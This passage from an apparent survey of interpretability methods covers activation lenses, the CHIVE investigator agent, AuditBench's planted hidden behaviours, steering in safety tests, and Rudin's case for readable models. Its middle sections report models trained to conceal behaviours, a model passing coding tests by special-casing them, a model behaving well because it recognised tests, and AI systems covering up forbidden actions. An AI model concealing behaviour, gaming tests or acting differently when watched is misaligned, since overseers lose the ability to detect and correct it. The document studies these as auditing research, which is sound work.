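In the example, J swaps the two numbers, so the lens correctly reads Texas. In a real model, the rates vary from one word piece to the next, and some positions give very noisy values that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts similar activations into groups, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. They describe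 the result as preliminary, but they have released the code and the lenses, and anyone can try them on Qwen3.6-27B through Neuronpedia.

Trained activation readers are language models that produce whole sentences about a network's activations, whereas a lens can produce only single word pieces. An activation oracle answers a question about the activations it receives, such as what topic they represent. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations without being given a question. In one published case, such a description suggested why a model had answered an English prompt in Russian. Some of the model's training examples came from Russian conversations in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

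That is a useful clue, but an investigator might have thought of it without looking inside the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined this case and three others from the same publication, and found that Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

### AI agents that investigate

Karvonen and colleagues also built CHIVE, a system that explains a model's behaviour without looking at its activations. It runs the model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI agent picks out unexpected responses. The agent then tries 5 to 15 changes to the prompt to see which make the behaviour more or less common. A second AI model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

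In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that picks a random whole number. The function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because it relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of doing the arithmetic. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

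In this experiment, the error rate fell by 83 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop. But the agent's account of why the names matter is an interpretation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the system's written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and treat only the measured changes as facts.

One CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model as the investigator, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. CHIVE needs only prompts and responses, so it can investigate closed models too.

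### Finding behaviour that someone planted

Researchers can test a tool by training a model to behave badly in secret and seeing whether an investigator using the tool discovers how. In an example from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model responds that it has no information about the user's gender, while its activations contain strong signals for "female".

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran the largest such comparison among these studies. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using only examples of good concealment for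 half of each group and also penalising confessions for the rest.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to list ten behaviours the model might have, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

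| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
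| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools examine the model's text output rather than its internals. The model either continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant (text completion), writes what a user might say next, or continues an answer whose first few words the investigator has chosen. In the successful versions, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for these techniques and returned all the results together.

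One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped. Another tool had the model write users' messages. The model made up users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue to investigate. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one model and 14 of 16 for another.

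Five tools used the model's activations: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations. When models had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When models had learned from example conversations and had the milder training, the tools made almost no difference. When models had the stricter training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from conversations.

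Some gains were much larger than the averages. One model expressed doubts about specific laws to regulate AI, and the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. It found the behaviour in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the tools that use a helper model let it find the behaviour in 15 runs without using the activations.

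A tool can reveal relevant evidence and still fail to help, sometimes because the agent using it fails to interpret that evidence correctly. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests it would face. The autoencoder showed features related to programming competition formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. At other times, the agent follows a false lead. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which probably explains much of why steering performed poorly.

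The success rates are limited evidence about the tools. The 896 runs with chat alone would give a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points if they were independent, but they weren't, because the models shared 14 behaviours. A different choice of behaviours could change the ranking. With Petri's transcripts, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on a model that agreed with users' mistakes, compared with 17 with chat alone. But the transcripts reduced its successes on a model that cared strongly about animals from 60 to 37. A more capable agent might also make better use of the same evidence.

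### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to see inside a model. If a model has learned to conceal a secret word, the word may show up in its activations even though nobody has mentioned it, so an investigator can look for ideas that don't belong in the conversation. This would not have worked for Gemma's mistake with the random numbers, because the prompt already contained "max" and "min".

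Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested three of the tools on natural behaviours. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would strongly affect the behaviour. CHIVE had already run the experiments, so the right answers were known. The researchers counted a change as having an effect if it altered the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as having none if by at most 15, and left out cases in between.

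The agent predicted no better with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder than by reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

The agent did use the tools, which sometimes revealed something relevant, such as an association the model had memorised, and sometimes misled the agent. The tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but hardly ever connected the two. For changes that did affect the behaviour, natural-language autoencoders stated the cause explicitly only 0.6% of the time. The agent therefore mostly had to guess whether that part of the prompt affected the behaviour.

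The test excluded tools that change activations, because changing them comes close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. It also covered only behaviours explainable by changes to a prompt. The tools might do better at detecting something with no clear trigger in the prompt, but testing that would need cases where somebody knew the right answer.

Researchers can also ask the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. The models' predictions improved greatly, becoming about as good as those Claude Opus 4.8 made from reading the same conversations. To test whether the predictions drew on the models' own internal states, the researchers trained a pair of small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no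 sign that either had private knowledge of itself.

Tools can also be good at correcting a behaviour without explaining it. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. For example, when it had to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

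A probe on the model's activations could predict which actions would be invalid before the model had written anything. Given a random invalid action and a random valid one, it scored the invalid one as more likely to be invalid 80% of the time. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If these rates held for all of the model's actions, the share that were invalid would fall from about 33% to about 10%.

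The researchers still couldn't explain how the mistakes arose. Changing the attention heads and neuron layers that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9% of these errors, and the researchers found no interpretable features behind the invalid choices when they used ready-made sparse autoencoders. The probe's direction also lost much of its effect after a small change to how the prompt listed the actions, so a developer using it would have to recheck it after every such change.

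### How laboratories use the tools

In 2025, Anthropic used steering in safety tests of its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour where earlier models sometimes did. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the problem, so 8% is not a precise estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test.

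Nanda, Engels and their team at Google DeepMind have given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with a clear result, partly because of their experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but didn't know how much accuracy would be enough or what it would allow them to do. They learned more from trying to use autoencoders for particular tasks, even though the results were mostly disappointing.

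They don't want everyone else to stop pursuing complete understanding, and they still support some research driven by curiosity. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker describes exploring records of Gemini 3's training simply because they contained strange behaviour, but recommends setting a time limit on such work. A commenter on the team's post thought this attitude would discourage important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years.

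Anthropic has since changed direction as well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the goal in an earlier essay as something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

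People may soon learn less from reading what models write. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, monitors will have to examine the activations.

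Another reason is that there are more and more incidents to investigate. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators may need to know what the model was trying to do, or which part of its instructions led it to act, and Anthropic has to explain the findings to the public. Anthropic also wants to predict how its training will make future models more or less likely to misbehave.

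These are good reasons to want reliable tools, but they don't make the existing ones reliable. Karvonen and three co-authors from Anthropic tested three tools on a simplified version of such an investigation and found no benefit. They note that Anthropic's published safety assessments use interpretability on questions that no other method can answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

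Goodfire still aims for something close to complete understanding. Cammarata proposes to reach it by having AI agents run very large numbers of experiments on a network's neurons, and thinks most neurons can be understood even in models with trillions of weights. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

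### The seven questions again

People often say that neural networks lack the tools that logistic regression has. The seven questions for a logistic regression give a way to check this:

| Question | Is there a tool for networks? | Does it give an error estimate? | Can outsiders use it on leading closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In which direction does an input push, and how strongly? | Yes: change the input and record the output | Yes, for an average over the cases tried | Yes, for parts of a prompt |
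| 2. How certain is that estimate? | Partly: train the network several times | This is the error estimate | No |
| 3. Does the model need the input? | Partly: retrain without it | No standard test | No |
| 4. How well does the model fit, and is it calibrated? | Yes: the same checks as for logistic regression | Yes | Yes, on questions with known answers |
| 5. What did each input contribute to one answer? | Yes: Captum and similar software | Only for the error from sampling | Partly: removal and LIME, but not gradients |
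| 6. What would change the decision? | Yes: solvers for small networks, altered prompts for large ones | Yes, for the effect of one change | Yes, but without proof that a change is the smallest |
| 7. Which records drove the fit? | Yes: influence functions and similar methods | Rarely | No |

Software exists for at least part of every row, but analysts lack a single program that prints the main answers together, as statsmodels does for a logistic regression. The second and third rows would remain difficult even with better software, because a network's weights have no useful standard errors and the usual significance tests don't apply to them.

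The table omits sparse autoencoders, lenses, activation readers and circuit tracing, which are meant to show what the parts of a network represent. That is already clear for a logistic regression coefficient labelled "smoker". These tools mainly lack validation. Researchers can score a tool when they know the right answer, either because they planted the behaviour or because they can test it by changing the prompt, but in those cases they hardly need the tool. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that a tool that fails where people can check it deserves less trust where they can't.

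Better methods wouldn't solve the problem of access. An outsider can send altered prompts to a closed model, which is enough to use many of the tools in the table, but can't record its activations, retrain it or search its training data. Even some of the tools that did best in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues may be unavailable. A company's chat service usually adds the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so customers can't easily make the model continue raw text or write the user's part.

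Finally, people can mean different things by the same question. "Why did the model answer in Russian?" could be about the prompt, and CHIVE might find that the model answers in English when a certain phrase is missing. It could also be about training, and then the answer is the conversations with untranslated replies. Both explanations could be correct. For a logistic regression, they would answer the sixth and seventh questions, and nobody would expect one calculation to give both.

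## Would a simpler model do as well?

A bank that used a short logistic regression would have little use for attribution graphs or AI investigators. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use models people can read from the start for decisions such as bail, medical treatment and credit, partly because explanations added afterwards can be wrong. She also calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate.

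### Explanations that differ from the model

Rudin usually uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original. If it agrees with the original for 90% of people, it is wrong about what the original does for the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell which group they are in.

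Even a close imitation may rely on different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to imitate it, found that race had an effect even after adjusting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, so race in the linear model could be standing in for effects of age and criminal history that the model misses.

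This objection is strongest against methods such as LIME, which explain a network by fitting a simpler model to imitate it. A counterfactual that an exact solver has checked is true of the network itself, but it covers only one change for one person.

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model made of three rules. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it and COMPAS had similar error rates. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, so if clerks mistyped 1% of them, about 73% of people would have at least one error in their record. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and outsiders can't read it mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so the fact that a simple model matches it is weak evidence that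 one could match a neural network.

In 2018, FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box (a model people can't follow) that predicted credit default, and then to explain it. According to Rudin, readable models did just as well on the data, and one of them won a special prize. Rudin suggests that governments ban black boxes from certain decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least make organisations report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

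### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin's explanation for these results starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The smoking and nicotine variables were a small example, since a model with weight shifted from one coefficient to the other would predict almost as well.

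Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f that satisfies

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

where θ is a small tolerance and the errors are on the training data. If this set is large, it probably contains some simple models. A wavy curve usually has a smoother curve close to it, and if everything close to the wavy curve is accurate enough, so is the smoother one.

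Noise in the outcomes makes the set larger. Suppose a complicated rule determines who falls ill, and a simple rule agrees with it for 95% of people. Without noise, the complicated rule is right 100% of the time and the simple one 95%. If random noise reverses 30% of the outcomes, the complicated rule is right 70% of the time and the simple one 68% (0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30%). The gap shrinks from five percentage points to two. The complicated rule also becomes harder to learn, because a flexible model will fit some of the noise.

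Semenova and colleagues tried increasingly complicated models on 52 datasets. On each one, the error fell and then levelled off, while good models became a shrinking share of all the models available. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found a similar decline in that share on 19 datasets.

None of this guarantees that a good simple model exists for a particular problem, or that it will be easy to find. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, though specialised software found the three rules for Broward County in under a minute. Another program, RiskSLIM, produces scorecards, which are logistic regressions with small whole numbers as coefficients. One predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests, adds one for being 18 to 24, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and has two other items. The log-odds are the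 total minus 1, so one point means a risk of 50% and three points mean 88%.

### From coefficients to curves

Rudin doesn't recommend plain logistic regression for most problems. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where risk should change with age in a straight line. A generalised additive model drops that requirement by replacing each coefficient with a curve:

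log-odds = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In the illness model, f(age) might fall slightly until 40 and then climb steeply. If f(60) is 2.5, a 60-year-old smoker has log-odds of −4 + 2.5 + 0.7 = −0.8. A doctor can look at a graph of the curve and object to any part of it. Caruana and colleagues used this kind of model to find the suspicious effects of asthma and chest pain.

A model that adds together one curve per input keeps much of what makes logistic regression easy to examine. Removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give an input the same score, which is the height of the input's curve at the person's value minus the curve's height at the baseline. An analyst can still find the smallest set of inputs to change to alter the prediction by ranking the inputs. The warnings about overlapping inputs and about causes also apply to curves.

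Separate curves for each input can't represent the XOR rule. An input that is either on or off has only two points on its curve, so the model is still a logistic regression. The usual remedy is to add a function of two inputs, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which an analyst can draw as a contour map. For XOR, the map has four points, with a value of 1 where exactly one input is on and −1 otherwise.

Such maps can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular programs draw contours so irregular that nobody can check them against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative allows each pair of inputs only a single smooth hill, whose sides may differ in steepness. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

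### Accuracy on tables

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared many models on four collections of classification datasets. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| Additive model (EBM) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
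| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Network trained on each dataset (RealMLP) | 84.6% | 86.2% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Network pretrained on tables (TabICLv2) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. TabICLv2 is trained in advance on artificial tables. It takes the labelled records together with the new case and makes a prediction without changing its weights.

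Replacing straight lines with curves gained four to eight percentage points. The additive model was then within about one point of the network trained on each dataset, much as Rudin would expect. The pretrained network beat the additive model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training records per dataset, so their results don't show how the models compare on large datasets.

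A public benchmark called TabArena shows a wider gap. It gives models Elo ratings, as in chess, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one that a model will beat its rival on a dataset. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, list 99 entries, including these:

| Model | Elo rating | How much lower the best entry's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 35% |
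| Additive model (EBM), tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM), tuned | 1,368 | 18% |
| Network trained on each dataset (RealMLP), tuned | 1,406 | 16% |
| Pretrained network (Kumo-Tabular) | 1,957 | 4% |

By these ratings, the pretrained network should beat the additive model on about 99% of datasets, though often by a small margin. This lead is new; in the benchmark's first ranking, *TabArena* (2025), the network RealMLP was only 37 points ahead of the best boosted trees. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and couldn't make any. That now looks too strong as a general claim about tabular data, although these ratings average over both noisy and cleaner datasets.

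Rudin also replies that benchmarks hold the data fixed. On a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, different methods performed within 1% of each other on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came when power engineers read the logistic regressions and noticed mistakes in the records. Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac told Breiman a similar story in 2001. A colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 weights to score credit, and Hoadley's large scorecard slightly outperformed it. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

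How well a simpler model does depends heavily on the work people put into its inputs. *Interpretable Neural Networks for Panel Data Analysis in Economics* (Yang, Zheng and E, 2020) tests models that use monthly insurance payments to predict whether people in a Chinese city had jobs. With a full set of hand-made inputs, such as how many kinds of insurance a person paid for, logistic regression was right 92.8% of the time, and the best random forest or ordinary network was right 92.9%. With only some of those inputs, logistic regression fell to 87.0%, while the more complicated models stayed at 92.9%. A bank can therefore often match a network with a simpler model, but it may have to pay an analyst to work out what the network would have learned by itself.

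### Images and text

No small additive model comes close to a neural network at recognising photographs or writing text. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) does, however, show a logistic regression that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with one coefficient per pixel. Ink at the left and right sides counts towards zero. This works because the digits are centred and the model only has to distinguish two of them. In ordinary photographs, a bird can be anywhere, and a dark pixel in the middle may belong to the bird or to the sky behind it.

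A model that only adds up separate contributions from each pixel cannot detect even an edge. Two neighbouring pixels form an edge when one is light and the other is dark, which is the XOR rule again. An additive model could include a map for each pair of pixels, but an image with 150,528 input values has about 11 billion pairs, and recognising a wing requires combining many edges.

The same difficulty arises with text. A logistic regression on word counts can sort film reviews fairly well, because "awful" usually means the same thing wherever it appears. But it can only score "not bad" by adding the separate weights for "not" and "bad".

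The argument from noise doesn't help here either. As Rudin says, a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. When chance has almost no effect on the answers, few of a simple model's mistakes can be attributed to noise, and there may be no simple model that performs nearly as well as the best one.

### Networks designed to be readable

Some researchers build networks whose parts have a meaning from the start. Yang and colleagues did this for the insurance data. The first layer of their network converts each payment into "paid" or "not paid", the next combines the seven kinds of insurance into one number, and the third measures how long ago that number last changed permanently. A logistic regression then makes the prediction. The network was right 94.5% of the time, more often than any model with hand-made inputs, but its designers had to know that lasting changes in payments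 would matter.

For photographs, Rudin describes prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. A network might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those in training images of that species. The final score is a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the standard networks they were adapted from. However, ordinary hidden layers calculate the similarities, so a person can see that two throats were scored as similar but not why.

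Readable versions of the pretrained table networks have a similar gap in accuracy. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) make each prediction a weighted average of the training labels, so anyone can see how much each record counted. They report accuracy similar to that of existing table networks on 55 datasets, but the method was 0.5 to 4.7 points behind TabICLv2 in the later comparison by Eisenberg and colleagues, whose own method was 0.3 to 1.6 points behind. That method fits a linear rule for each person, using records that TabICLv2 represents as similar. The rule's coefficients are easy to read, but an input with a coefficient of zero may still have affected the prediction by changing which records the method chose.

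The start-up Guide Labs has applied the idea to language models. Its chief executive is Julius Adebayo, who led the tests of saliency maps on scrambled networks. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a module that forces every prediction through a list of concepts people can understand. A user can see which concepts contributed to a word, and strengthen or suppress them without retraining the model.

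Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) released such a model, trained on 1.35 trillion word pieces. It performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That comparison doesn't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the models differ in other ways. Ismail and colleagues report no loss of performance from the module. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* found that representations matched human concepts better as models grew, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as Steerling-8B, so nobody knows yet whether these results would hold for the strongest models.

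The training rewards the model for activations that match human labels. A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* suggests that this could make a model look readable even if the labelled concepts have no real effect on its decisions. Researchers could test this by intervening on one concept at a time.

Another approach, weight-sparse training, simplifies the whole network instead of one step. It forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections for a person to trace. Barez and colleagues list it among the ways to design for interpretability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models this way. The models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as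 much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### When the readable model is wrong

Breiman would have objected to choosing a model for its readability. If a model fits badly, its coefficients may describe something that isn't there. He complained of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of articles that claimed to have proved something "because the coefficient was significant at the 5% level", with little thought for whether a linear model could have produced the data. The XOR records are an extreme case. Logistic regression gives both inputs a coefficient of zero, so a reader would conclude that neither matters. Someone who switched the inputs of an accurate network on and off would find the real pattern.

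Rudin agrees that linear models are often too simple, but thinks Breiman gave up on readable models too early. Breiman's main readable alternative was a 1984 method for building decision trees one split at a time, and modern computers can search for much better trees. Still, a readable model is sometimes less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an additive model. The study concludes that keeping the black box and explaining it works well on its datasets, because predictions rebuilt from the explanations were almost as good. It also warns that explanations spread over forty inputs would pass this test but be useless to a practitioner.

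Accuracy doesn't prove that a flexible model describes the world correctly either. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, points out that models with indistinguishable accuracy can process the data in substantially different ways. A network that had learned the asthma pattern would have been accurate on the hospital's records but dangerous as a guide to treatment. The Rashomon effect therefore weakens both sides' claims to have found the truth. It makes a good readable model more likely to exist, but an equally good model may rely on different inputs. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that good models can make different predictions for the same person, so a borrower's result may depend on which model the bank happened to choose. The paper suggests measuring how much an input matters across all the good models instead of relying on one.

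Semenova and colleagues recommend running several standard methods before searching for a simple model. If the methods perform about equally well, the search is likely to succeed. If a network predicts new data clearly better than an additive model does, the additive model is missing something, and an analyst should find out what before trusting its curves.
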